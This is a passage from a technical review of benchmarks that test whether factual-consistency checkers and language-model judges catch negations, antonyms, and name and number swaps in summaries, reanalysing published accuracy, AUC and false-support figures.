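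| Checker | Source sentence, unedited (true) | Source sentence, antonym (false) | Reference summary, unedited (true) | Reference summary, antonym (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 73% | 65% | 41% | 37% |
| DAE | 67% | 65% | 78% | 75% |
| FEQA | 81% | 72% | 37% | 27% |
| BERT | 76% | 72% | 77% | 60% |
| RoBERTa | 93% | 88% | 52% | 48% |
| ELECTRA | 80% | 74% | 74% | 67% |

On source sentences, none of the six checkers did much better than chance at telling a copied sentence from one with a reversed verb or adjective. Balanced accuracy ranged from 51% for DAE to 54% for FEQA, with FactCC and RoBERTa in between. FactCC had a much lower false-support rate than RoBERTa, at 65% against 88%, but it also rejected far more of the true sentences.

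The two columns in each half of the table don't consist of exact minimal pairs, because a sentence with several verbs and adjectives produced several antonym claims, while a sentence without a usable antonym produced none. When Chen and colleagues examined 50 of the antonym claims by hand, 10% had the wrong label, so even a perfect checker would appear to accept some false claims. Neither problem is large enough to explain false-support rates of 65% and above.

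Oddly, FactCC rejected 27% of sentences copied word for word from the source. Its 512-token input limit may partly explain this, since the articles averaged 779 tokens.

#### Why FactCC seems to improve

Chen and colleagues report each result as the change in accuracy from the unedited claims to the edited ones. FactCC's accuracy on reference summaries rises from 40.62% to 63.20% after antonym substitution, an increase of 22.58 points.

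Most of the 23-point rise in accuracy comes from a change in which answer is correct. FactCC is right when it accepts an unedited summary, since those are all true, and when it rejects an antonym version, since those are all false. It rejected about 59% of the true summaries, so its accuracy would have risen from 41% to 59% even if the antonyms had made no difference to its verdicts. That accounts for about 19 of the points, and only the other four reflect any response to the antonyms.

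FactCC rejects so many true reference summaries because people wrote them in their own words. About 78% of the three-word sequences in these summaries don't appear in the source, whereas FactCC was trained on copied or lightly reworded sentences. FEQA's accuracy rises from 37% to 73% for the same reason.

The same arithmetic explains the largest fall after antonym substitution, where RoBERTa's accuracy on source sentences drops from 93% to 12%. A checker that accepted 93% of claims, edited or not, would have dropped to 7%, so the fall mainly reflects RoBERTa's tendency to accept any claim that looks like the source.

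#### Bounds for numbers and names

The number and name sets are harder to use because they mix true and false claims. In the number set, a false claim may contain another figure of the same type from the source, or an added "after", "more than" or "less than" that changes the meaning. A true claim may restate a date, such as "before May 2003" for "in October 2002". In the name set, a false claim contains another name of the same type or a partly altered personal name, while a true one shortens a name, such as "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah". Chen and colleagues also barred any swap in which one name contains the other, so "Smith" can't become "John Smith" and count as false.

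A single accuracy figure for such a mixture only sets limits on the false-support rate. The number set for source sentences contains 12,477 false claims and 2,706 true ones, and FactCC gave the right verdict on 62.02% of the total, or about 9,416. Provided that the labels are right, it therefore wrongly accepted between 25% and 46% of the false claims. The upper limit applies if FactCC accepted every true claim, since it then rejected only 6,710 false claims and accepted the other 5,767. The lower limit applies if it accepted no true claims, since all 9,416 right verdicts were then rejections of false claims, and it accepted the other 3,061.

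The same calculation for every checker gives these false-support rates on source sentences:

| Checker | Antonym | Number or date edit | Name swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 65% | 25–46% | 0–23% |
| DAE | 65% | 53–74% | 41–80% |
| FEQA | 72% | 53–75% | 35–75% |
| BERT | 72% | 64–86% | 47–86% |
| RoBERTa | 88% | 72–93% | 56–95% |
| ELECTRA | 74% | 61–83% | 45–85% |

FactCC is the only checker whose ranges are far enough apart to rank the edits. It missed antonym edits most often, then number edits, then name edits. The order is the same on the three collections of model-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail, where its false-support rate was 78–87% for antonyms, somewhere between 27% and 56% for numbers, and at most 24% for names.

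FactCC was trained on name and number swaps in articles from the same collection, but not on antonyms, which explains much of this order. Chen and colleagues later raised its scores on these sets by adding edits of the same kind to its training data. AdvFact replaces each name with another of the same type, and FactCC still caught at least 77% of these swaps in source sentences. This makes it less likely that FactCC learned only to reject absurd claims, such as a coach called Bordeaux.

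The three entailment models did much worse, accepting at least 45% of the false name swaps even under the most favourable assumption. This fits the reliance on word overlap that HANS exposed, since most of the swaps reuse names from the source.

AdvFact has no negation set, so it can't test the prediction that FactCC catches an inserted "not". Chen and colleagues derived its four kinds of edit from claims that FactCC had already got wrong, so the test is useful for finding FactCC's weaknesses but a poor basis for estimating how it handles small edits in general.

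### The 150-claim test

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested negation separately, on a much smaller set of claims. The team included researchers who led the FactCC, SummaC and QAFactEval papers. They selected 150 claims by hand because the FactCC program sometimes produces bad examples. The set had 25 claims for each of five FactCC edits (date, name, negation, number and pronoun) and 25 true claims.

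They ran three specialised checkers and 17 language models, which are now several generations old. Each language model received up to 15 prompts, and the results by edit type are averages over those prompts. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted, so apart from the first column of figures, lower is better:

| Checker | True claims | Date swap | Name swap | Negation | Number swap | Pronoun swap |
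|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| QAFactEval | 96% | 16% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| DAE | 96% | 88% | 56% | 72% | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 25% | 23% | 18% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 1.3 | 72% | 18% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 22% |
| Average of 17 language models | 82% | 55% | 56% | 44% | 51% | 61% |

There are 25 claims of each type, so one claim moves a specialised checker's score by four percentage points. QAFactEval, for example, missed one negation claim (4%) and two name claims (8%). Where SummaC scored 0%, it caught all 25 claims, but a checker that misses 11% of such claims in the long run would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

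SummaC may also have had an advantage. If the version tested was SummaC-Conv, it had already been trained on FactCC's automated edits. Laban and colleagues suspected that the specialised checkers were over-optimised for this simple task. The claims were also single sentences, so averaging over a longer summary couldn't hide an edit.

QAFactEval's result goes against the prediction that question-answering checkers catch swaps more reliably than negations. It missed only one negation in 25, whereas FEQA's score barely changed after non-entity errors in *GO FIGURE*. QAFactEval's check for unanswerable questions may explain this, because it should flag a question such as "Who was not in Paris?" The prediction therefore seems to hold for FEQA but not for question-answering checkers in general.

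DAE accepted 96% of the true claims and more than half of the false ones. Averaging probably contributed to the false acceptances, because a wrong date may lower the scores of only one or two of the twenty or so links in a sentence. This is SummaC's dilution problem within a single claim. Averaging doesn't explain why DAE caught 13 of 25 number swaps but only 3 of 25 date swaps, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

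#### What the language models' averages hide

The averages for GPT-4 combine good prompts with bad ones. Its balanced accuracy was 91.3% with plain instructions and 90.1% when the prompt included worked examples. Asking it to reason step by step gave 85.7%, and asking it to add evidence after its answer gave 78.0%. When the prompts told it to act as a journalist checking facts before publication, its balanced accuracy was only 66.3%.

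This spread is larger than any difference between edit types in GPT-4's row of the table. With plain instructions, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 91.3%, so it must have accepted fewer than 18% of the false claims overall, even if it accepted every true claim. The average over all prompts was about 22%.

Of the 17 language models, 16 caught more negations than name swaps. The evidence that negation is easier is weaker than this count suggests, because all 17 were tested on the same 25 negations and the same 25 swaps. If the chosen negations happened to be easy, every model would have benefited. For GPT-4, the difference between the two types is about one claim.

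Laban and colleagues also examined whether the models had found the error when they rejected a claim. Human annotators checked more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models. Nine models gave a correct explanation less than 10% of the time, and only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard did so more than half the time. GPT-3.5 had higher accuracy than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct explanations. Some of the successes in the table are therefore probably cases where the model rejected the claim without finding the error.

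In a further experiment, the models were given only the 125 false claims and told to look for one kind of error and ignore the others. GPT-4 found 24 of the 25 name swaps, but its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 20.5%, so it must have flagged about 117 of the 125 claims as containing a name error. It may have detected that most of the claims contained some error, or it may have been flagging claims more readily in general. We can't tell which, because the experiment included no true claims.

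The same paper introduces SummEdits, a larger benchmark of edited summaries, mainly because the human labels in existing benchmarks had proved unreliable.

### Entity swaps in medical summaries

You and Guo (2025) ran a more recent test with rule-based name swaps in *PLAINQAFACT*. They took 200 abstracts and their plain-language summaries from CELLS, a collection of biomedical papers whose authors had summarised their own work for lay readers. Each abstract served as the source, and a program made a false version of its summary by swapping medical terms, such as the names of viruses and diseases.

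These edits are less obviously absurd than "Smith was in Jones". The program replaces a term with a related but different one from the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary. It favours replacements that an entailment model classifies as contradicting the original sentence and that a language model scores as fluent. Most of the swaps are probably extrinsic because the new terms come from an outside vocabulary, though a replacement may occasionally also appear in the abstract.

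You and Guo report AUC, so 50% is chance. The last column gives the result when GPT-4o edited the same summaries, using a mixture of number, name, verb, antonym and negation edits:

| Checker | AUC, rule-made name swaps | 99% confidence interval | AUC, mixed edits by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 98.4% | 96.4–99.7% | 99.3% |
| PlainQAFact | 90.2% | 85.9–93.9% | 93.8% |
| QAFactEval | 89.4% | 85.5–93.2% | 93.5% |
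| AlignScore | 75.9% | 69.5–81.8% | 89.6% |
| QuestEval | 66.0% | 58.7–72.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 65.7% | 57.8–73.3% | 83.4% |
| SummaC | 61.7% | 54.2–68.7% | 67.6% |
| DAE | 56.8% | 52.6–60.9% | 55.0% |

PlainQAFact, You and Guo's own checker, uses question answering and searches medical reference works when a sentence seems to add information missing from the abstract. Its lead over QAFactEval is not statistically significant.

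Every checker except DAE did worse on the rule-made name swaps than on the mixed edits, and the drop was largest for Llama and AlignScore. The two columns differ in both who made the edits and the kinds of edit, so we can't tell from this comparison whether medical name swaps are harder than other edits.

SummaC's result is surprising given its perfect score on the 25 name swaps in the 150-claim test. The more likely explanation is that the "true" summaries contain unsupported text, since lay summaries often add definitions and background that the abstract doesn't contain. In a related set that You and Guo drew from the same collection, medical annotators found that 44% of the sentences added explanations, and about two-thirds of those had no support in the abstract. Unsupported explanations therefore appeared in about 29% of all sentences in the kind of summary that the test treats as factual.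 Dilution is an unlikely explanation because the edits were spread through the sentences of each summary.

SummaC should give a low score to sentences that the source doesn't support, but the test counts this as an error whenever an edited summary scores higher. SummaC's AUC of 61.7% is therefore low partly because it applies the stricter definition of support. The same is true of the AUCs for AlignScore and QAFactEval.

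GPT-4o may have benefited from the opposite tendency. Its medical knowledge could help it recognise, without relying on the abstract, that an added definition is true or that a statement about a swapped virus is false. It separated the two sets of summaries almost perfectly, with an AUC of 98.4%, but a test with invented drugs and diseases would be needed to show how much of that came from checking the source.

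## Tests with edits written by people or language models

A program that swaps names at random often produces nonsense, and it usually edits sentences copied from the source. People and language models can write more plausible errors and put them into summaries that paraphrase the source. Two benchmarks from 2023 tested checkers on such errors. SummaC, which caught nearly every rule-based edit in the 150-claim test, did little better than chance on both.

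### Errors written by crowd workers

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *BUMP*, paid crowd workers to put errors into the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles. A worker read an article and changed its summary as little as possible to introduce exactly one error. This gave 889 minimal pairs. Workers had to write a particular type of error for 693 of the pairs, while a separate group wrote whatever error they liked for the other 196.

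The types depend on the role of the changed words. A predicate error changes what happened, as when "urged" becomes "discouraged". An entity error changes who or what was involved, and a circumstance error changes the time, duration or place. Each of these three errors can be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes six types. The seventh type, a coreference error, gives a pronoun or similar reference the wrong antecedent. Ma and colleagues checked every edit by hand and relabelled the 16% that didn't match the assigned type.

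BUMP's error types do not correspond to negation, entity-swap and number edits. A changed date is a circumstance error, but a changed quantity is an entity error, and so is replacing "homegrown" players with "foreign" ones. An inserted "not" would presumably count as a predicate error, along with every changed verb. BUMP therefore has no separate results for negations or numbers.

Ma and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original summary scores higher than its edited version. They also report AUC, which compares every original with every edited summary, including those of other articles. A checker can rank every pair correctly and still have a poor AUC. For example, if it gives three originals 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and each edited version 0.05 less, all three pairs are in the right order, but the AUC is only 67% (6 of 9 comparisons) and no threshold separates the true summaries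 from the false ones.

The table includes three checkers not mentioned above. BARTScore uses the probability that a summarisation model assigns to the summary, given the article. CoCo measures how such probabilities change when it removes relevant parts of the article. Q² is another question-answering checker.

| Checker | Assigned errors: pairs ranked correctly | Assigned errors: AUC | Free-choice errors: pairs ranked correctly | Free-choice errors: AUC |
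|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 92% | 60% | 93% | 57% |
| CoCo | 91% | 56% | 85% | 55% |
| DAE | 88% | 64% | 76% | 59% |
| QAFactEval | 84% | 72% | 86% | 71% |
| QuestEval | 79% | 62% | 76% | 57% |
| SummaC | 68% | 56% | 73% | 57% |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 67% | 53% | 69% | 54% |
| Q² | 66% | 64% | 66% | 61% |
| FactCC | 60% | 57% | 48% | 52% |

BARTScore's 92% isn't good evidence that it checks facts. BUMP contains no fact-preserving edits, so a checker that scored the original wording above any altered version would also do very well. An unexpected word can lower a summary's probability, and so its BARTScore, whether or not it makes the summary false. The low AUC suggests that BARTScore varies much more from one summary to the next than between an original and its edited version.

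Q², by contrast, has the second-highest AUC but one of the worst results on pairs. Ties may explain this. If none of its questions is about the edited text, both versions get the same score, which counts as a failure on the pair but as half a success in the AUC.

The AUC figures may also slightly understate the performance of all the checkers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some reference summaries may have contained unsupported statements before anyone edited them, and the AUC counts those originals as true. The pair test is less affected, since the edited version is still the worse of the two.

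#### Which errors the checkers missed

The next table gives the AUC for each assigned type of error. Each type has only around 100 pairs, so a difference of a few points means little.

| Type of error | Pairs | QAFactEval | Q² | DAE | BARTScore | FactCC | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | 116 | 67% | 57% | 60% | 61% | 50% | 53% |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 76 | 74% | 60% | 59% | 58% | 51% | 57% |
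| Entity, intrinsic | 128 | 78% | 72% | 70% | 64% | 63% | 58% |
| Entity, extrinsic | 115 | 78% | 73% | 68% | 64% | 57% | 58% |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 82 | 71% | 63% | 64% | 55% | 62% | 57% |
| Circumstance, extrinsic | 78 | 74% | 64% | 61% | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Coreference | 98 | 58% | 57% | 61% | 60% | 58% | 50% |

The question-answering checkers did best on entity errors, as expected from their design. FactCC, whose training data contained no replaced verbs, performed at chance on predicate errors. SummaC also performed at chance on coreference errors, ranking only 47% of those pairs correctly, possibly because splitting a source into sentences may separate pronouns from the names they refer to.

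Which error types are harder to detect depends on the measure as well as the checker. BARTScore correctly ranked 97% of the pairs with an intrinsic predicate error and 85% of those with an intrinsic circumstance error. For QAFactEval, the figures were 79% and 82%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that intrinsic errors are harder to detect than extrinsic ones. For entity errors, this is clearest with measures of word overlap such as ROUGE-2, which ranked 86% of the extrinsic pairs correctly but only 66% of the intrinsic ones. SummaC ranked 79% and 76% correctly, and QAFactEval did slightly better on the intrinsic pairs. In the free-choice set, QAFactEval did worse on intrinsic entity errors (79%) than on extrinsic ones (89%), but that set has only 28 intrinsic entity pairs.

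The workers who chose their own errors sometimes wrote subtler ones. An article mentioned a lift shaft that several businesses used, and the summary called the lift "communal". A worker told to write an entity error replaced the shaft with a staircase, and nine of the twelve checkers ranked the pair correctly. Another worker, free to choose, changed "communal" to "private", and only four checkers ranked that pair correctly. When workers chose their own errors, DAE and FactCC ranked fewer pairs correctly than with assigned errors, but SummaC ranked more.

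### Edits proposed by GPT-3.5

SummEdits, the benchmark that Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, built, is larger and also contains harmless edits. They made it in three steps:

1. An annotator read a source and a "seed" summary, and discarded the summary if it was badly written or unsupported. Only 58% of the seeds passed. Even among those that GPT-3.5 had written, 17.8% were unsupported.
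2. GPT-3.5 proposed many small edits to each remaining seed, some meant to preserve its meaning and some meant to make it false.
3. The same annotator labelled each edited summary as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. Laban and colleagues dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

The annotator already knew the source by step 3, so each judgement was quick. The whole benchmark cost about $3,000. It has 6,348 edited summaries, of which 37% are supported. At least two annotators labelled 1,419 of them. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.92 without the borderline cases and 0.82 with them.

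In a summary of a Shakespeare scene, GPT-3.5 changed "discuss" to "ponder", which left the summary supported. In another version, it swapped the Romans and the Volscians, so that an alliance endangered the wrong side. The two kinds of edit are about the same size, with an average of 3.6 words inserted and 3.7 deleted in supported summaries, and 3.6 and 3.4 in unsupported ones. A checker therefore can't succeed just by detecting changed wording, though it might in BUMP.

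All the figures below are balanced accuracies. In the column headed "GPT-4 with seed", GPT-4 also received the unedited summary.

| Sources | SummaC | QAFactEval | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with seed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 62.1% | 74.6% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Podcasts | 58.5% | 64.0% | 83.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| US bills | 55.7% | 54.4% | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Chats | 54.7% | 66.3% | 82.9% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
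| Shakespeare scenes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Research abstracts | 59.7% | 67.5% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Meetings | 56.6% | 62.4% | 80.4% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Earnings calls | 64.4% | 72.9% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Sales calls | 59.0% | 68.5% | 87.6% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Sales emails | 57.7% | 64.2% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| Average | 58.8% | 65.7% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

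GPT-3.5 averaged 71.3% and DAE 55.7%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and an older OpenAI model were the only language models in the original comparison to beat QAFactEval. On the 150 rule-edited claims, SummaC and QAFactEval had beaten every language model.

#### Results by type of edit

Laban and colleagues sorted the false summaries by the edits they contain. They define an entity edit as any change to an "entity or phrase" that alters the meaning.

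| Edit in the false summary | Share of false summaries | SummaC | QAFactEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average of 13 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity or phrase changed | 78% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 70.7% | 82.2% | 61.4% |
| Antonym | 48% | 56.8% | 65.0% | 70.6% | 81.3% | 62.9% |
| Unsupported fact added | 22% | 55.3% | 64.3% | 74.2% | 87.0% | 64.1% |
| Negating word added | 18% | 57.3% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 92.7% | 69.7% |

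Negation was the easiest edit for all 13 checkers to detect. Balanced accuracy understates the gap between negation and other edits, because false summaries count for only half of the score. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 10.5 points lower on entity edits than on negations. If every row uses the same supported summaries, its false-support rate was 21 points higher on entity edits.

On the same assumption, the published figures also put limits on the false-support rates themselves. GPT-4 did best on false summaries that contained all four types of edit, with a balanced accuracy of 94.3%. The share of supported summaries it accepted and the share of these false ones it rejected therefore add up to 188.6%, so it must have accepted at least 88.6% of the supported summaries. For entity edits, the two shares add up to 164.4%, which means that GPT-4 rejected between 64.4% and 75.8% of the false summaries.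 Its false-support rates were therefore roughly:

- 24–36% for entity edits
- 26–37% for antonyms
- 15–26% for added facts
- 3–15% for negations

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because a summary can contain several types of edit. The shares in the table add up to 166%, so the average false summary contains 1.7 types. Laban and colleagues found that summaries with more types were easier for checkers to classify, with average balanced accuracy rising from 59.2% for one type to 62.5% for two, 69.2% for three and 74.1% for four. If negations tend to appear alongside other edits, checkers may be catching those edits rather than the negations.

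That effect could explain the whole advantage of negation only if a typical negated summary had about three types of edit, well above the average. Some of the apparent benefit of multiple edits may also come from negation, since every summary with all four types contains one. Results for each type on its own would settle this, but the published breakdown doesn't include them.

The sorting was also imperfect. GPT-4 assigned the types, using a prompt that Laban and colleagues had chosen with the help of 200 hand-labelled examples. On those examples, its recall was 0.92 and its F1 score (which combines recall with precision) was 0.85. These scores imply a precision of about 0.79, so about one in five of the types it assigned was wrong.

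SummEdits has no separate category for numbers and dates. Most changed figures presumably count as entity edits, so the results can be used to compare negation edits with entity edits, but not name changes with number changes.

GPT-3.5 wrote all the edits, which might favour models similar to it. Laban and colleagues tried other models, but many rewrote the whole summary when asked for a small change. GPT-3.5 also wrote the seeds for half the domains, although the checkers did about equally well whether or not it had written the seeds.

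QAFactEval did better on entity errors than on predicate errors in BUMP, but better on negations than on entity edits in SummEdits. This is partly because BUMP's predicate errors include every kind of changed verb, not just negated ones. QAFactEval was also especially sensitive to the number of edit types in a SummEdits summary, and its score rose from 59.4% with one type to 76.5% with four. Neither benchmark cleanly tests whether QAFactEval handles negations better than swapped names.

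### What the unedited summary adds

In the "with seed" condition, Laban and colleagues added the verified seed summary to the end of the source, so the source contained a statement almost identical to the one GPT-4 had to check. GPT-4's average rose from 82.4% to 88.9%, which closed about three-quarters of its gap to human performance.

So GPT-4 could usually tell that an edit had changed the meaning when it had the original wording to compare. Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant part of the source and matching it to a summary in different words. The gains by domain fit this explanation. They were largest for bills (14 points), Shakespeare scenes (12) and meetings (10), where a summary has to compress legal language, verse or a long discussion. They were about 4 points for chats and research abstracts.

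The seed may also have helped because a reworded but accurate summary is easier to accept next to its accurate original. Balanced accuracy doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accepting more supported summaries.

When someone copies a claim from a source and then falsifies it, the original sentence is still in the source, and a checker can compare the claim with it as it would with the seed. Given this result, SummEdits probably understates how well checkers catch such claims, at least when the source is short enough for the checker to find the original sentence.

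### Why SummaC does well on copied sentences and badly on summaries

SummaC's fall from near-perfect results on the 150 claims to 58.8% on SummEdits could have several causes.

The change of subject matter explains little of SummaC's low scores. SummaC scored 62.1% on the news articles in SummEdits, only about three points above its average across that benchmark. BUMP consists entirely of news, from the same collection as FactCC's training articles, and SummaC's AUC on BUMP was 56%.

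A badly chosen threshold might have lowered SummaC's accuracy on SummEdits, but it can't explain the low AUC on BUMP. If a checker's higher scores consistently mean that support is more likely, its balanced accuracy can't exceed its AUC at any threshold. That would limit SummaC to a balanced accuracy of about 56% on BUMP.

Averaging over sentences probably hurts results on SummEdits somewhat, but it shouldn't change which summary in a BUMP pair scores higher. SummaC still failed to give the edited summary a lower score in 32% of the pairs with assigned errors. In those pairs, the edit either barely changed the entailment scores or raised them.

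The most convincing explanation is that the summaries paraphrase their sources. When a claim is a copied sentence with one name changed, SummaC's entailment model compares it with a source sentence that is otherwise identical. A summary sentence may have no such match. For example, a source might say "Smith flew to Paris on Monday. He signed the contract there the next day," and the summary might say "Smith signed the contract in Paris." Neither source sentence entails the summary on its own, because the first doesn't mention the contract and the second doesn't name Smith or Paris. SummaC would then find little support even for the true claim and might score it 0.30, so changing Paris to Rome might lower the score only to 0.25.

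The supported summaries in SummEdits make this worse, since GPT-3.5 reworded them again.

SummaC's results on summaries written by models are consistent with this. Ma and colleagues cite an AUC of 80.9% for SummaC on QAGS-C, a set of model-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, which is 25 points higher than on BUMP. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail tend to stay close to the article's wording, so their sentences are easier to match. Their errors may also be more obvious than the minimal edits crowd workers made for BUMP, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

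Any training on FactCC's examples probably gave SummaC only a small additional advantage on the rule-made edits. Salesforce's *Factual Consistency in Summarization* (2023), the page that accompanies the benchmark's code, lists the version in its SummEdits results as SummaC-Conv. If the 150-claim test used the same version, training on the examples changed only how SummaC weighs its entailment scores, and both tests used the same entailment model.

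Adding the seed summaries to the sources and running SummaC again would help to test the paraphrase explanation. If paraphrase is the main problem, SummaC's balanced accuracy should rise sharply. Laban and colleagues report results with the seed summary for GPT-4 only.

### Newer models

Salesforce added newer models to the SummEdits results until December 2023. Claude rose from 59.9% in version 1.3 to 73.6% in version 2 and 74.4% in version 2.1. Gemini Pro scored 75.5%, below GPT-4's 82.1% on that list. Small open models did much worse, with 57.8% for Mistral 7B and 50.4% for Llama 2 7B. The list has no results by type of edit, and all of these models are now several generations old.

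The benchmark is still in use. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses the benchmark's summaries to test whether a checker can detect an error in an unfinished summary as soon as the unsupported words appear.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent models in a related test. Language models wrote supported summaries of news and encyclopaedia articles, then introduced a specified error into each. Some of the errors are subtler than a swapped name. One method turns a prediction into a fact, for example by changing "forecast growth" to "grew" in a sentence about a company. Another drops a qualification, shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Bai and colleagues checked the 519 test examples by hand.

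A model had to name the type of error or answer that there was none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt had no worked example. It leaves out coreference errors and reversed links between events. The group sizes aren't published, but the percentages and the total of 519 examples imply the counts shown.

| Model | Predicate (85) | Entity (21) | Circumstance (29) | Added fact (38) | No error (252) |
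|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 76% | 45% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 76% | 38% | 63% | 76% |
| o3 | 80% | 62% | 59% | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 57% | 62% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 67% | 34% | 82% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 76% | 59% | 87% | 81% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those from SummEdits. A model that flags a wrong city but labels it an entity error instead of a circumstance error gets no credit, although it would have rejected the claim. The figures therefore give only an upper limit on the false-support rate, which for GPT-4o is 24% on entity errors and 55% on circumstance errors. The true rates may be far lower. The test has 21 entity errors, so each one changes the entity figure by nearly five percentage points.

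The last column is easier to interpret, because any answer other than "no error" rejects a supported summary. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 252 supported summaries (59%), while GPT-4o rejected 15%. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's acceptance of supported summaries to 92% but left GPT-5's at 41%. GPT-5 may apply a stricter standard of support than the human annotators did, or being asked for the type of error may make it more likely to report one.

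## Tests of language models as judges

Researchers often have a language model grade an answer without a text to check it against, so the model can rely only on its training. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared this practice with two alternatives. GPT-4-Turbo's results changed greatly when it had a text to compare with the answer.

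### Edited answers with and without a reference

Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo insert errors into long answers it had written, and graduate students checked every edited answer. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 483 contained a factual error, and three groups of these resemble the edits discussed so far: 87 wrong names (such as "London" for "Poland"), 74 wrong numbers ("1887" for "1987") and 91 "opposite facts", which replace a statement with its negation ("will have" becomes "won't have").

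A judge graded these answers in three formats, each with its own definition of a miss:

- In the single-answer format, the judge scored the original and the edited answer separately, without a reference. It missed the error if the score stayed the same.
- In the pairwise format, it chose between the two answers, once in each order. It missed the error unless it picked the original both times.
- In the reference format, it scored the edited answer with the original beside it as the correct answer. It missed the error if it gave 10 out of 10.

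The table shows the share of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed:

| Format | Wrong name | Wrong number | Opposite fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, score only | 67% | 70% | 57% |
| Single answer, explanation then score | 51% | 59% | 46% |
| Single answer, explanation then score, with a grading rubric | 67% | 77% | 65% |
| Pairwise, verdict only | 41% | 61% | 40% |
| Pairwise, explanation then verdict | 47% | 52% | 57% |
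| Pairwise, told to look for fabrication and given detailed rules | 28% | 40% | 27% |
| Reference | 9% | 8% | 0% |

Only the last row resembles a test of whether a source supports an answer, since the other formats give the judge no source. The other rows show how poorly judges catch errors from background knowledge alone. Without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo failed to mark down about half of the wrong names and numbers even in its best single-answer format. Claude 3 Opus did worse with the same prompt, missing 75% of the wrong names and 89% of the wrong numbers.

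The low figures in the last row depend on a very strict cut-off. A judge that gives a wrong date 9 out of 10 counts as having caught it, but most users would accept an answer with that score. The published counts allow a looser cut-off, at which a score of 9 or 10 means "supported":

| Judge, with reference | Wrong name accepted | Wrong number accepted | Opposite fact accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
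| GPT-4-Turbo | 28% | 36% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 80% | 43% |

All three judges now show the same order, missing wrong numbers most often and opposite facts least often. This agrees with GPT-4's results on SummEdits, where negation was also the easiest edit to detect. But a score of 9 out of 10 may mean that the judge detected the wrong number and penalized it only lightly. A wrong year does less damage to a long answer about history than a reversed statement does, and the score combines whether there is an error with how much it matters.

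The strict cut-off also rejects many harmless rewordings. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to only 63% of them, and Llama 3 70B to 13%. Llama gave full marks to only two of the edited answers in these three groups, but this near-perfect record mostly reflects how rarely it gave a 10 to any answer.

These models are more than two years old, and the study is mainly useful for its comparison of formats. In more recent tests, the judge receives a real source. Most of these tests come from law, where a citation identifies the text that should support a claim.

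### Legal claims checked against a court's opinion

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven language models on PARCEL, a set of 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter assert something the decision doesn't mention. Each model received the full decision, one claim and a minimal prompt without worked examples, and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

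A language model made the false claims by altering the supported ones, with the decision in front of it. Three of its seven methods bear directly on small edits:

- An entity swap replaces a name with another from the same decision, as in the intrinsic swaps described earlier.
- A logic reversal inverts the outcome, for example from "affirmed" to "reversed", which amounts to an antonym substitution.
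- A missing detail is a plausible fact that the decision omits, such as the length of a sentence, a filing date or the trial judge's name. It resembles an extrinsic number or name edit, except that it adds something instead of replacing it.

Demir and Canbaz report one false-support rate for all contradicted claims and one for all absent claims. For the individual methods they report only three-way accuracy, which also counts it as a mistake when a model rejects a claim but gives the wrong label. The last three columns below therefore give upper limits on the false-support rate.

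| Model | Supported claims accepted | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | Entity swap, wrong label | Logic reversal, wrong label | Missing detail, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 99% | 1% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99% | 2% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 3% | 13% | 6% | 3% | 23% |
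| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 7% | 13% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 9% | 12% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 4% | 49% | 19% | 2% | 55% |

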